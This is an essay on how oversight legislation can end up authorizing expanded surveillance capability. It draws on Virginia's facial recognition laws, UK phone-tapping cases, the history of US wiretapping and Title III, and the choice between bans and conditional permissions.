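# How AI oversight legislation can turn into authorization for expanded capability

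## How a law that limits a technology can also permit it

Oversight legislation sets rules for how public bodies, and sometimes companies, may use a technology. Legislators usually present these rules as limits, but the rule that restricts how an agency uses a tool may also be the rule that first lets the agency use it. Examples include statutes on telephone tapping and the early laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

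Whether a law that limits a technology restricts or expands its use depends on the baseline, meaning what was lawful, unlawful or unsettled, and what agencies did in practice, before the law passed. Suppose a new law says, "No agency shall use facial recognition except to find a missing person, with a supervisor's approval." A police force that could lawfully run face searches for any purpose loses every use but one, and now needs approval for that one. A force that was under a complete ban gains a use. A force whose lawyers could not say whether the searches were lawful can now search for missing persons with confidence, but can no longer argue that other searches are lawful.

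Virginia enacted a law that let local police use facial recognition while restricting its use by the State Police. In 2021 the legislature had barred local and campus police from buying or using the technology unless a statute expressly allowed it. Eight months after the ban took effect, lawmakers voted to lift it and permit facial recognition in certain circumstances, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The ban had never covered the State Police, but amendments brought them under the new act, according to *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade body for security firms. The act therefore newly allowed local police to use facial recognition for 14 purposes and limited the State Police to the same 14. Jay Leftwich, a sponsor of the bill,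 asked of the State Police, "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" That was a fair question about the State Police, because the ban did not cover them, but without the new act local police would have remained under the ban.

### Five kinds of clause

Most oversight bills combine a handful of basic clauses, and the samples below are again invented.

| Clause | Sample line | Effect |
|---|---|---|
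| Prohibition | "No agency shall run facial recognition on live video." | Makes a use unlawful |
| Condition | "An agency that uses facial recognition shall log every search." | Attaches a duty to a use, without settling whether the use is lawful |
| Authorization | "An agency may use facial recognition to identify a dead person." | Gives a body power to do something it had no clear power to do before |
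| Savings clause | "Nothing in this Act affects a power that an agency has under other law." | Leaves an existing power or right untouched |
| Non-authorization clause | "Nothing in this Act makes lawful a use that was unlawful before it." | Stops anyone from inferring a permission from the rest of the text |

Real statutes rarely separate limits on a technology from permission to use it. In 2022 Virginia's legislators replaced a ban that began with "No" and allowed exceptions after "unless" with a 12-word authorization, "A local law-enforcement agency may use facial recognition technology for authorized uses". The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) also contains pages of conditions and prohibitions, which make up most of its text. An algorithm must find the right person at least 98 percent of the time in federal tests. Police must publish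 a policy before the first search, and they may not cite a match in a warrant application or track an identified person through public places in real time.

The word "except" in the missing-person clause is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, it marks only where the prohibition stops, so other law determines whether a search for a missing person is lawful. On a broad reading, the legislature implied permission to search by stating when an agency may do so. A non-authorization clause establishes the narrow reading. Virginia's 2021 ban contained a similar clause, under which a statute that "does not refer to facial recognition technology" could not count as express authorization, so police could not rely on their general powers for permission. The campus-police section of the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, returned to that text on 1 July 2026, when the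 2022 permission expired.

If a bill leaves a question open, a court may take years to rule on it, but the agency interprets the law sooner. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a guide for US congressional staff, notes that federal agencies may interpret a new law behind the scenes while they assess their own compliance.

A savings clause, which keeps existing powers in place under a new law, is harmless if the limits of those powers are clear, but otherwise it preserves the confusion. Britain's Post Office Act 1969 let ministers go on requiring the Post Office to pass messages to the police "for the like purposes and in the like manner" as before. The government later argued that these words had made the practice of 1968 legally binding, so that only Parliament could widen it. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they went to court,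 doubted this because no clear legal limits had existed in 1968, and ministers had since twice enlarged the working definition of "serious crime" without going to Parliament.

### Why a public body needs a legal basis

That argument arose in the case of a man named Malone, whom the police suspected of handling stolen goods and whose telephone they had tapped. No statute gave them the power to do this. Malone sued, and in 1979 an English judge, Sir Robert Megarry, rejected his claim, reasoning that tapping could go on "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". Megarry was uneasy about the result and said the subject urgently needed legislation.

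In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state needs more than the absence of a ban to interfere with private life and correspondence. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows such interference only "in accordance with the law". The court interpreted this to require a specific law that defines a public body's discretion clearly enough to protect people against arbitrary use. British phone tapping had detailed procedures, and published figures suggested that ministers granted few warrants. The court still found a breach, because nobody could say with reasonable certainty which of the rules were law and which were policy that a minister could change. It found a second breach in the Post Office's practice of giving the police records of the numbers people dialled, which English law allowed but did not regulate.

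In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights restated that a measure needs some basis in domestic law, not just a practice, and that people must be able to find that law and foresee its effects. A statute can still fail this test. The court's guide to Article 8 cites *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a facial recognition case in which the judges strongly doubted that Russia's provisions met the test, because the wording seemed to allow the processing of biometric data in connection with any type of judicial proceedings.

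British ministers had resisted legislating on interception. In 1980 the Home Secretary told Parliament that a statute would let the courts inquire into the practice, which "must surely limit" its use. The government gave way after the European ruling against tapping without a legal basis. The Interception of Communications Act 1985, as the legal scholar Hilaire Barnett describes it, both made intentional interception a crime and gave the Secretary of State a statutory power to issue warrants. One of the Act's three grounds for a warrant, the country's economic well-being, was absent from the government's 1980 account of the warrants it granted to the police, customs and the Security Service. Under the European rule, a state that loses a case because a practice lacks a legal basis can either end the practice or pass a law authorizing it, and states often prefer to pass the law.

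In the United States the starting point is usually closer to Megarry's. The law professor Barry Friedman, in *Private Data/Public Regulation*, sums up the working rule for police data as "collect, and legislatures can regulate if they wish". The main constitutional obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches and seizures, but much police data-gathering falls outside it. Courts generally do not treat it as a search when police observe what people do in public, or obtain records that people have given to a bank or telephone company. The Supreme Court has made exceptions, holding for instance that police carry out a search when they use a court order to obtain seven days or more of a phone's location records, but Friedman regards these as a small step. Legislatures have not filled the gap either. *Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015) calls statutes that govern policing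 "few and far between". Some federal powers do not depend on Congress. *Boundaries of Law* (Korff, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), a study of surveillance in 14 countries, traces American bulk interception of international communications mainly to an executive order, which the president issued under powers claimed directly from the Constitution.

The contrast is not absolute. American courts require statutory authority for some government actions, such as an agency's subpoena for documents, and their rulings can prompt a legislature to act, as they did before the federal wiretap law of 1968. European states do not always follow their own rule. Korff and colleagues list France and Germany among the countries where surveillance outside the known legal framework has come to light, and they found the law in Russia and Turkey too unclear to tell legal operations from extralegal ones.

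Friedman wants to reverse the American default, so that no agency may collect surveillance data in bulk until a legislature has authorized and regulated it. He and Danielle Citron argue for the same rule in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, partly on the principle that elected bodies should decide such things and partly because of incentives. Legislators have little to gain from regulating the police, so they will tend not to act while the police can collect data without a statute. Under Friedman's rule, the police would need a statute and so would have a reason to seek one. He accepts that collection would then continue under statute. The drawback is that every law regulating surveillance would also permit it.

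The risk a bill poses therefore depends on the legal system. In a country that has joined the Convention, a bill made up entirely of conditions may supply the legal basis that an agency lacked, so a non-authorization clause can make a practical difference. In an American state where police already search faces freely, the same bill may be the first limit on the practice. The greater risk there is replacing a ban with a list of permitted uses, as Virginia did.

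### Scope, frequency and capacity

When people say that a law "expanded" surveillance, they may mean that more uses became lawful (scope), that agencies carried out a lawful use more often (frequency), or that agencies gained new equipment, databases or staff (capacity). These can change independently, as they did in Virginia.

Virginia's act expanded the purposes for which local and campus police may use facial recognition from none to 14, but actual use hardly changed. The act requires departments to report their use, but *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, found that no local or campus department had reported any in 2023 or 2024. Officials then surveyed the departments and received 154 usable replies. Three departments said they had used the technology. Two had not reported it in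 order to protect ongoing investigations, as the act allows, and the third had not known that it had to report. The other 151 had not used the technology, and most had never considered it. Those that had not considered it most often cited a lack of money. Only eight mentioned difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules, which suggests that the act's conditions did little to limit use.

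The Virginia State Police had a facial recognition system until March 2024 but reported no use of it in 2022, 2023 or 2024, although Leftwich had told colleagues in March 2022 that the agency was using the technology. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again lists zero queries.

These figures show far less recorded use under an express permission than a retired police major from Northern Virginia described from before the ban. He told a legislative committee in 2022 that the technology had helped in "thousands of cases". That number may be too high, since it comes from an advocate for the bill, through an industry association. The zeros may not last. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reported in 2025 that police in Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people, had started a programme with the face-search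 company Clearview AI.

### The missing comparison

We can tell whether a law changed the scope of permitted use by comparing its text with the baseline. Showing that it changed frequency or capacity requires evidence of cause. A rise after the law passes is weak evidence, because use might have risen anyway as software got cheaper, crime changed, or neighbouring police forces recommended a product to each other. The court in Malone's case compared the number of tapping warrants with the growth in crime and telephones, and a fair count needs at least that kind of comparison.

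A better test compares the place that passed the law with a similar place that did not. Suppose police in one state ran 200 face searches in the year before a law and 500 in the year after, while police in a neighbouring state without the law went from 200 to 450. Searches rose by 300 in the first state and 250 in the second, so the law's estimated effect is 50 additional searches.

That figure holds only if use in the two states would have followed the same trend without the act, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Legislatures often act when demand is already rising. In Virginia, for example, killings that followed the 2021 ban weighed heavily in the debate over lifting it. The act that permits searches often also requires police to report them, so a jump in recorded searches may reflect only the new reporting. Police in one state can also ask colleagues across the border to run a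 search for them, which distorts the counts in both states. Virginia's zeros do not prove that its act permitted nothing, because a lawful power can go unused until someone funds it.

### Routes from limit to permission

A law meant to limit a technology can drift towards permitting more than its makers said it would, and this can happen in several ways. A bill may give firm legal ground to a programme that an agency already runs without it. An exception to a ban may become a grant of power, which is worth checking for in the exceptions to the EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police. Data that an agency gathered for one purpose may be used for another, which is called function creep. Friedman writes that police first used licence-plate readers to spot stolen cars, then decided to keep the readings in case they proved useful later. Oversight duties can create capability when an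 agency has to build a database to comply. An approval requirement may change little except the paperwork if a colleague gives the approval or if breaches have no consequences. A vague standard such as "appropriate" may let the officials it is meant to bind decide what it requires. A power may also outlast its end date if the legislature renews it out of habit or lets activity already under way continue.

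## Establish what was lawful before the bill

All of these routes start from the baseline, so a drafter has to establish it before judging any clause. Statutes alone are not enough, because an agency may interpret a prohibition so narrowly that it carries on as before or, on its superiors' orders, do much less than the law allows. The drafter also needs court rulings, the agency's legal opinions and internal orders, and records of what its officers did. These sources often disagreed in the history of American wiretapping, and people who measured the federal wiretap law of 1968 against different sources reached opposite verdicts on it.

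### Wiretapping before 1968

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover wiretapping. Treasury agents had listened to a bootlegger's calls for about five months through taps on wires outside his premises. The five-justice majority reasoned that there had been no search or seizure because the agents had neither entered his property nor taken anything tangible (Spritzer, *Electronic Surveillance by Leave of the Magistrate*, 1969).

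Some federal agents were still barred from wiretapping after the ruling. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had prohibited it throughout the Justice Department, and the manual of the department's Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, listed it under "unethical tactics". The Treasury's Prohibition Bureau had no such rule. When it moved to the Justice Department in 1930, the department had two policies, and Attorney General William Mitchell let both bureaus tap with approval from senior officials. This account comes from the *Final Report* (1976) of the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate.

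Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 made it a crime for any person to intercept a wire or radio communication and divulge its contents. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that this applied to federal agents and barred wiretap evidence from federal trials. Two years later it also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up what they overheard. The Justice Department kept tapping phones, arguing from the word "and" that an agent broke the law only by both intercepting a call and divulging it. Attorney General Robert Jackson wrote to a congressman in 1941 that "any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires". His successor, Francis Biddle, added that an agent who reported a call to a superior had not divulged it.

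Jackson had banned FBI wiretapping in March 1940. Less than three months later, President Franklin Roosevelt overrode the ban in a private memorandum that let Jackson approve taps on "persons suspected of subversive activities against the Government". Roosevelt asked him to keep the taps to a minimum and to limit them as far as possible to foreigners. FBI telephone taps rose from 6 in 1940 to 519 in 1945, according to the totals that Attorney General Edward Levi compiled for the Senate in *Levi Testimony* (Duval and Levi, 1975). In 1946, Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew the permission. Clark quoted Roosevelt's memorandum without its limits and added cases "vitally affecting the domestic security, or where human life is in jeopardy". Truman signed. An aide noticed the omission in 1950, and the White House drafted but never issued an order restoring the original terms.

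New York and several other states passed laws authorizing police taps in spite of section 605, and in 1952 the Supreme Court let state courts hear the evidence even though the taps were illegal. In 1957 the Court declared that such state laws conflicted with section 605, but police went on tapping. In a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which a senator had printed in the Congressional Record (1965), Buffalo law professor Herman Schwartz wrote that state and local officials tapped "with complete impunity". He added that the Justice Department's reading of section 605 ignored that it also prohibited any "use" of an intercepted call. Prosecutors exploited the confusion. In 1961 Manhattan's district attorney dropped a case against seven drug dealers, citing a ruling that introducing wiretap evidence was a federal crime. Schwartz noted that the legal problem had been common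 knowledge for years and that a bill to permit wiretapping was then before the Senate.

The federal government restricted its own wiretapping before Congress acted. In June 1965 President Johnson forbade federal staff to tap telephones except in national security investigations that the attorney general had approved. FBI telephone taps fell from 260 in 1964 to 82 in 1968. Such a directive is a weak part of any baseline because the next president can withdraw it, but it was in force when Congress debated the wiretap bill.

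Two rulings in 1967 then overturned *Olmstead*. In *Berger v. New York*, the Supreme Court considered an order that had let investigators keep a recording device in an attorney's office for 60 days. New York's statute allowed such orders if a prosecutor, or any police officer above the rank of sergeant, swore that there was reasonable ground to expect evidence of crime, without having to name the crime. The Court struck the statute down. In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth from which a gambler passed on betting information. The Court held that this was a search, although nobody had trespassed. It added that the surveillance would have been constitutional if a judge had approved it in advance, because the agents had first gathered evidence of the man's habits and then listened on only six occasions. It left open whether national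 security taps needed a warrant.

Spritzer, who opposed all police eavesdropping, saw that *Katz* could lead to more of it, because the justices had in effect told Congress how to write an eavesdropping law that would survive in court. Eavesdropping warrants required such a law because the federal rules of the time provided for warrants only to seize certain kinds of property.

By the middle of June 1968, police had almost no lawful way to tap phones in an ordinary criminal case. *Katz* ruled out taps without a warrant, no federal rule provided for warrants to seize conversations, and section 605 kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials. As *Inadmissibility of Wiretap Evidence in State Courts* describes, the Supreme Court barred such evidence from state trials too in *Lee v. Florida*, two days before the new Act became law. An unknown number of officers tapped phones anyway.

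### What Title III changed

Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 begins by banning anyone from intercepting a telephone call or private conversation except as the Act specifically provides. Interception alone became an offence, so the Justice Department could no longer rely on the distinction between intercepting and divulging.

The Act then sets out how police can obtain permission. A senior prosecutor must approve each application, which must be for a listed offence. In 1968 the federal list included murder, kidnapping, bribery, embezzlement, drug offences, bankruptcy fraud and the transmission of betting information. States could add other crimes "dangerous to life, limb, or property" that carried more than a year in prison. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit the offence. The prosecutor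 must also show necessity by explaining which other methods investigators have tried or why those methods would not work.

An order lasts at most 30 days, though the judge can renew it on a fresh application. Officers must limit their interception of conversations unrelated to the case, a requirement called minimization. The target must receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless the judge finds good cause for delay. Other people whose calls the police overheard receive notice only if the judge thinks justice requires it. Judges and prosecutors must report every order to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which reports to Congress each year.

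Other provisions are looser. In an emergency involving national security or organized crime, officers may start listening first and apply for an order within 48 hours. Officers may also pass what they hear to other officers whose duties call for it. With a judge's approval, prosecutors may use evidence of crimes that the original order did not mention.

A drafter can set out these changes in two columns.

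| Title III newly forbade | Title III newly allowed |
|---|---|
| Tapping a line, even if the listener tells nobody | Using the results of a lawful tap as evidence in federal and state trials |
| Private bugging of rooms and booths, which section 605 did not reach | Police bugging with a judge's order |
| State taps on terms as loose as New York's | State taps under a state law that meets the federal conditions |
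| Criminal-case taps that run on for years without review | Repeated 30-day renewals, with no fixed maximum |
| | Federal taps in ordinary criminal cases, which Johnson's directive had stopped |
| | Emergency taps for up to 48 hours before an application |

How much belongs in the left column depends on the baseline date. Compared with the law of 1966, the Act added a requirement that police get a warrant, but *Katz* had already imposed one by June 1968. Compared with the law of June 1968, the Act's new prohibitions mainly restricted private eavesdroppers, while police gained a procedure, a power and usable evidence.

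### Did the Act legitimate eavesdropping?

Schwartz argued that it did in *The Legitimation of Electronic Eavesdropping* (Schwartz, 1969). According to Spritzer's summary, Schwartz strongly doubted that police needed to eavesdrop and thought Congress might have done better to leave the rules to the Supreme Court. Schwartz's 1965 report gives the reasoning in more detail. The usual proposal at the time was to allow a little wiretapping for a few major crimes under close judicial supervision, which Schwartz called "no compromise at all". He argued that physical factors made it almost impossible to limit a tap, and that many judges did not even try to control the police. He also argued that merely knowing the power existed would make people less willing to speak freely.

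Schwartz compared legal wiretapping with an effective ban, which did not yet exist, so any permission counted as a loss. He accepted that officials ignored section 605 but concluded that Congress should strengthen it. The press saw the Act in similar terms. Time's *The New Line on Wiretapping* (1969) reported that Congress had "expressly legalized electronic eavesdropping for the first time" for serious crimes, and that Richard Nixon had promised to take full advantage of the law.

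Defenders of the Act compared it with earlier practice. Schwartz himself later wrote, in an encyclopedia entry, that federal and state officials and private parties had wiretapped extensively before 1968, with few prosecutions. If so, Congress replaced hidden, unlawful wiretapping with wiretapping approved by judges and recorded in public reports. The Justice Department later told Congress that the Act had struck "an appropriate balance" between privacy and law enforcement.

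G. Robert Blakey, a law professor who had been chief counsel to a Senate subcommittee on criminal law from 1969 to 1974, defended the Act's origins in lectures that appear in *Electronic Surveillance* (Blakey and Hogan). He called it a myth that the Act came from southern resentment of the Supreme Court and public fear of crime. He said Congress had followed the Court's guidance, and that the idea of a federal court-order system went back to Mitchell in 1931. Critics doubted this account. J. S. Albanese argued in *Wiretapping and the Crime Control Ideology* (1980) that the Justice Department had manipulated public opinion in the 1960s to build support for wiretapping.

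Blakey's lecture also contains evidence for the defenders' baseline. He told his audience of prosecutors that from about 1959 to 1965 the FBI had bugged organized crime figures outside the Fourth Amendment, and that the best information had come from those bugs. The practice was real, but the defence is weak in its use of the word "replaced", which assumes that unlawful tapping stopped once a lawful procedure existed.

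The FBI's own records allow a rough test of this at federal level, though the result depends largely on which earlier year is used for comparison. In 1968 the bureau used 82 telephone taps and 9 microphones without warrants. In 1971 federal judges issued 285 orders under the new Act, and the FBI used another 101 taps and 16 microphones without warrants. The total of 402 is more than four times the 1968 figure. But in 1964, before Johnson's directive took effect, the FBI had used 260 taps and 106 microphones, so the 1971 total is only about a tenth higher.

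The test has other weaknesses. The 1971 orders cover every federal agency, while the earlier totals cover only the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained in 1965 of "unrestrained and injudicious" methods at other agencies. The FBI also counted a tap again each time it reinstalled it. Still, court-ordered taps came on top of warrantless ones, which presidential policy had already reduced by 1968, so the figures do not show that one simply replaced the other.

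### Offences and orders since 1968

The list of offences has grown a great deal. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let federal prosecutors seek orders for electronic messages, but not voice calls, when investigating any federal felony. Congress added terrorism, chemical weapons and computer fraud offences in 2001 and antitrust offences in 2006. The number of states with wiretap laws has also grown, from 25 in the late 1970s, by Blakey's count, to 44 in 2025.

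The number of orders also rose, though not steadily. The figures below come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Court-authorized orders for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* for the years to 1996 and from official court reports after that. The 2015 split between federal and state orders comes from The Washington Times (2016), which also noted that judges refused no applications that year.

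| Year | Federal orders | State orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 33 | 268 | 301 |
| 1971 | 285 | 531 | 816 |
| 1973 | 130 | 734 | 864 |
| 1979 | 87 | 466 | 553 |
| 1989 | 310 | 453 | 763 |
| 1996 | 581 | 568 | 1,149 |
| 2004 | 730 | 980 | 1,710 |
| 2010 | 1,207 | 1,987 | 3,194 |
| 2015 | 1,403 | 2,745 | 4,148 |
| 2024 | 1,290 | 1,007 | 2,297 |
| 2025 | 873 | 862 | 1,735 |

These totals partly support Schwartz's case. Judges authorized nearly 14 times as many taps in 2015 as in 1969, under a law that its supporters had presented as a strict control. But the longer list of offences explains little of the growth. Drug offences were on the list from the start, and they accounted for 821 orders in 1996, according to the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 2519*, and 3,174 in 2014, according to a later edition of the same table. That increase is almost as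 large as the increase in all orders. A more recent official report gives only 2,107 drug orders for 2014, but even by that count drug cases explain about half of the rise. Gambling, which made up 42 percent of orders in the late 1970s according to Blakey, accounted for 13 orders in 2014.

Wiretap use has also fallen without any narrowing of the statute, so a fall in use does not prove that a law limits use. A national commission that reviewed the Act in the 1970s found that federal drug agents had cut back on wiretaps because each one produced more evidence than they had staff to follow up. In the U.S. Courts' latest report, *Wiretap Report 2025*, the total is 58 percent below that of 2015. The Drug Enforcement Administration's orders dropped from 1,157 to 416 in a single year, which the agency attributed to clearing a backlog. Homeland Security investigators attributed a fall from 133 to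 23 to government shutdowns, new priorities and the loss of staff. Encryption may also make wiretaps less attractive. Officials encountered it in 296 federal wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 269 of them.

According to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), the reports also exclude surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and recordings that one party to the conversation agreed to. They leave out most pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials, and all unlawful taps, which the two sides of the 1968 argument disagreed about most.

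Even lawful wiretap orders are reported late or incompletely. The first published total for 2010 was 3,194, but late reports raised it to 4,207. In 2025 prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the 1,735 orders. Court officials left out any report that failed their quality checks, but some errors still get through. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* explains in a footnote that average costs fell 95 percent because wiretaps in Suffolk, New York, had been reported at a total cost of $4.5 billion the year before. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that judges and prosecutors have criticized the reports as outdated and incomplete, but that no other count is published regularly.

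Counting orders is also a poor way to measure surveillance. Blakey reported that in the late 1970s the average tap picked up 738 conversations among 68 people, and that 28 percent of the conversations were incriminating. In 2014 the average was 4,349 communications among 100 people, and about 20 percent were incriminating. Modern totals include text messages, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the communications intercepted in 2014 were not incriminating, despite the minimization rule, which supports Schwartz's argument that a tap is hard to confine. A single order can also run for a long time. In the 2024 report, one drug investigation in Queens, New York, had 24 extensions and lasted 683 days.

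Drafters of an AI bill should collect usage figures before it passes, since a new reporting duty can by itself make use appear to jump. The bill can require the agency to publish a record of its AI use over the previous two or three years, along with its legal opinion on why that use was lawful.

### A savings clause for the president

Title III left national security surveillance alone. Section 2511(3) stated that nothing in the Act or in section 605 "shall limit the constitutional power of the President" to take the measures he thought necessary against foreign attack, to gather foreign intelligence or to protect national security information. The same applied to measures against the violent overthrow of the government and "any other clear and present danger" to it. The clause did not settle whether the president had any power to tap without a warrant, and the Supreme Court had declined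 to decide that question in *Katz*.

After 1968, according to the Church Committee, Justice Department officials could approve a warrantless tap in a national security case if it met any one of five criteria, which followed the wording of the clause almost phrase by phrase. Legislators had described a power that might exist, and officials used that description as the test for exercising it. The Nixon administration claimed that the power extended to domestic groups. The ACLU complained that this had spread "a chill and a pall" among legitimate protesters, Time reported.

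The claim reached the Supreme Court in 1972 in *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called the *Keith* case after the trial judge. The government had charged three defendants with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its agents had overheard Plamondon on a tap that the attorney general had approved without a warrant. The government argued that Congress had recognized the president's authority to conduct such surveillance when it exempted national security from the Act's warrant requirement.

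The Supreme Court rejected this reading, and no justice dissented. The clause "certainly confers no power", Justice Lewis Powell wrote, because Congress "simply left presidential powers where it found them". He noted that Congress exempted interceptions by writing that they "shall not be unlawful", but listed the offences and the procedure in detail when it granted a power to tap. Powell thought it would have been incongruous for Congress to deal with national security in "a single brief and nebulous paragraph". The Senate debate also supported his conclusion.

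Since the clause granted no authority, the government needed authority from the Constitution. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment required a judge's prior approval for surveillance of domestic groups with no foreign connection. It expressed no view on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

*Keith* shows that careful drafting elsewhere in a statute can stop a savings clause from becoming a grant of power. But the correction took four years, and it came only because the government prosecuted someone whose calls it had overheard and the defendants asked to see the records. Most targets of intelligence taps never face trial. The clause also kept some influence after the ruling. The Justice Department limited warrantless taps to cases with a "significant connection with a foreign power", but in November 1975 Levi was still giving the Senate criteria that repeated the clause's three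 foreign categories. Warrantless FBI taps rose from 108 in 1972 to 190 in 1974.

When a bill preserves an agency's "existing authority", a legislator can ask the agency to put in writing what it thinks that authority is. If the answer is contested, the clause should not describe the power, because officials may adopt the description as a standard. A safer clause would be, "Nothing in this Act limits, creates or recognizes a power to intercept communications without a warrant." That wording would still leave the dispute to the courts. Congress went further in 1978, when it used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to repeal section 2511(3) and replace it with an exclusivity clause.

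## Choose between a ban, a conditional permission and no statute

A drafter who knows the baseline can recommend a ban, a conditional permission, or no statute, which leaves the matter to existing law and the agencies. American facial recognition law offers a comparison, because legislators have tried all three and often changed their minds. From 2019 through 2021, about two dozen state and local governments restricted the technology, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). By the end of July 2022, Virginia and New Orleans had each replaced a ban with a law permitting use.

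### What speaks for each choice

Under Friedman's rule, police may not collect surveillance data in bulk until a legislature has authorized and regulated the collection, so his remedy is a conditional permission. He accepts that the data has value, and notes that facial recognition was vital in identifying the people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. He also traces much of the harm to errors and misuse, which rules can reduce. In Minnesota, legislative auditors looked at 11,000 law enforcement staff who had searched the state's driver database and found that more than half had made "questionable" searches.

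In *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, he and Citron argue that collection should stop until an elected body has authorized it, the public knows about it, the police have shown that it works, safeguards limit the harm, and courts can review it. They write that this is not necessarily a call for a ban, though they doubt that much of today's bulk collection would meet these conditions.

Supporters of bans reply that rules themselves do harm by making a technology seem normal. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) explains how this might happen. Privacy law relies on social norms to decide which intrusions are serious enough to count as violations, but people can get used to being watched, so each small intrusion that the law ignores makes the next one look ordinary. For facial recognition, the argument implies that a short list of permitted searches will grow, because legislators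 will compare each proposed addition with the face searches police already run.

Familiarity does not always lead to acceptance, however. In November 2026 San Diego's council voted unanimously to stop using Flock's licence-plate readers, five months after a majority had voted to keep them, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* that several members had changed their minds as concern grew about privacy and police abuse.

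Civil liberties groups object more directly. In *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), the ACLU of Virginia and its allies opposed any police use in principle, partly because police use such tools disproportionately in Black and Brown communities. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigns to ban face surveillance altogether. Police and industry bodies see a ban as the loss of a useful tool. The trade magazine SDM warned that Virginia's ban would end a face-search system that police across the Washington, D.C., region had used more than 14,000 times since 2017, and that had helped to clear an innocent man. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans* cites Portland, Oregon, where, four months after the city's ban took effect, the mayor was asking the public to help "unmask" people who had committed violence at demonstrations. That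 episode does not show that face searches would have identified them.

Few people campaign for having no statute, though officials sometimes prefer it. In 2022 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, said police could use facial recognition safely under existing rules. A better argument for having no statute is that an agency then has to take the political risk of using a controversial tool itself. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) gives several examples. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition in 2001 and gave it up after it failed to identify a single person in their database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar systems but never switched them on, once they realized how much opposition they would face. A statute permitting live searches on conditions would have given those cities political cover.

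But the lack of a statute held back only the unpopular use. Police around the country routinely run face searches on photographs after a crime, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

### Virginia: a ban that invited a permission

Virginia's House adopted a version of the state's 2021 facial recognition law by 99 votes to 1, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 2031* (2021). The bill's sponsor, Delegate Lashrecse Aird, called it "a de facto ban", Government Technology reported. The law took effect on 1 July 2021 and required any later statute approving the technology for local or campus police to keep it under the department's "exclusive control". That condition would have ruled out Clearview AI and other commercial services, according to EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition*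 (2021).

The law was close to the default Friedman proposes and had the effect he predicts. Anyone who wanted local police to have the technology now needed a statute, so they had a reason to accept conditions. Clearview hired six lobbyists, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. Senator Scott Surovell, who introduced the 2022 bill, said developers had little say in the ban and came prepared the next year. Aird thought the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

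The Senate passed the new bill 27–13, according to Burke Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*, and 54 delegates supported it in the House. Members of the Legislative Black Caucus were divided. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who said he had been profiled as a Black man, thought the technology would help in many situations. Delegate Cia Price opposed the bill, citing a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested after a false match. When the bill came back with the governor's amendments, the House split 49–49 on adopting them, then accepted them 50–46.

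The 14 permitted uses start with identifying anyone whom police reasonably suspect of a crime, with no requirement that the crime be serious. Police may also identify:

- victims, witnesses, missing people and the dead;
- people who cannot identify themselves or communicate because of incapacity or disability;
- people who may be a danger to themselves or others;
- people in lawful detention, and suspects who conceal their identity;
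- traffickers, their victims and online recruiters for crime;
- people who may have obtained licences or other documents with a false or stolen identity.

The remaining uses are responding to imminent threats to public safety, life or national security, and vetting undercover officers. The Security Industry Association described the list as matching long-standing police practice, so the list rules out little. The main limits are in other clauses, such as the ban on real-time tracking. An operator who runs a search for a purpose not on the list commits a misdemeanour, and the State Police must dismiss any operator who does so twice.

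The act partly met Friedman and Citron's standard. An elected body had authorized the searches in public and attached penalties, but the act did not require police to show that the searches solve crimes. Its accuracy rule tests only whether an algorithm finds the right face. The act required annual reports to count the cases that a face search had helped to close, but departments reported no searches.

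The 2022 act also dropped the "exclusive control" condition. It let the State Police, for instance, enter a photograph in a company's image database for any authorized use. A legislature that bans a technology can say what a future permission must contain, but a later legislature can write a different permission.

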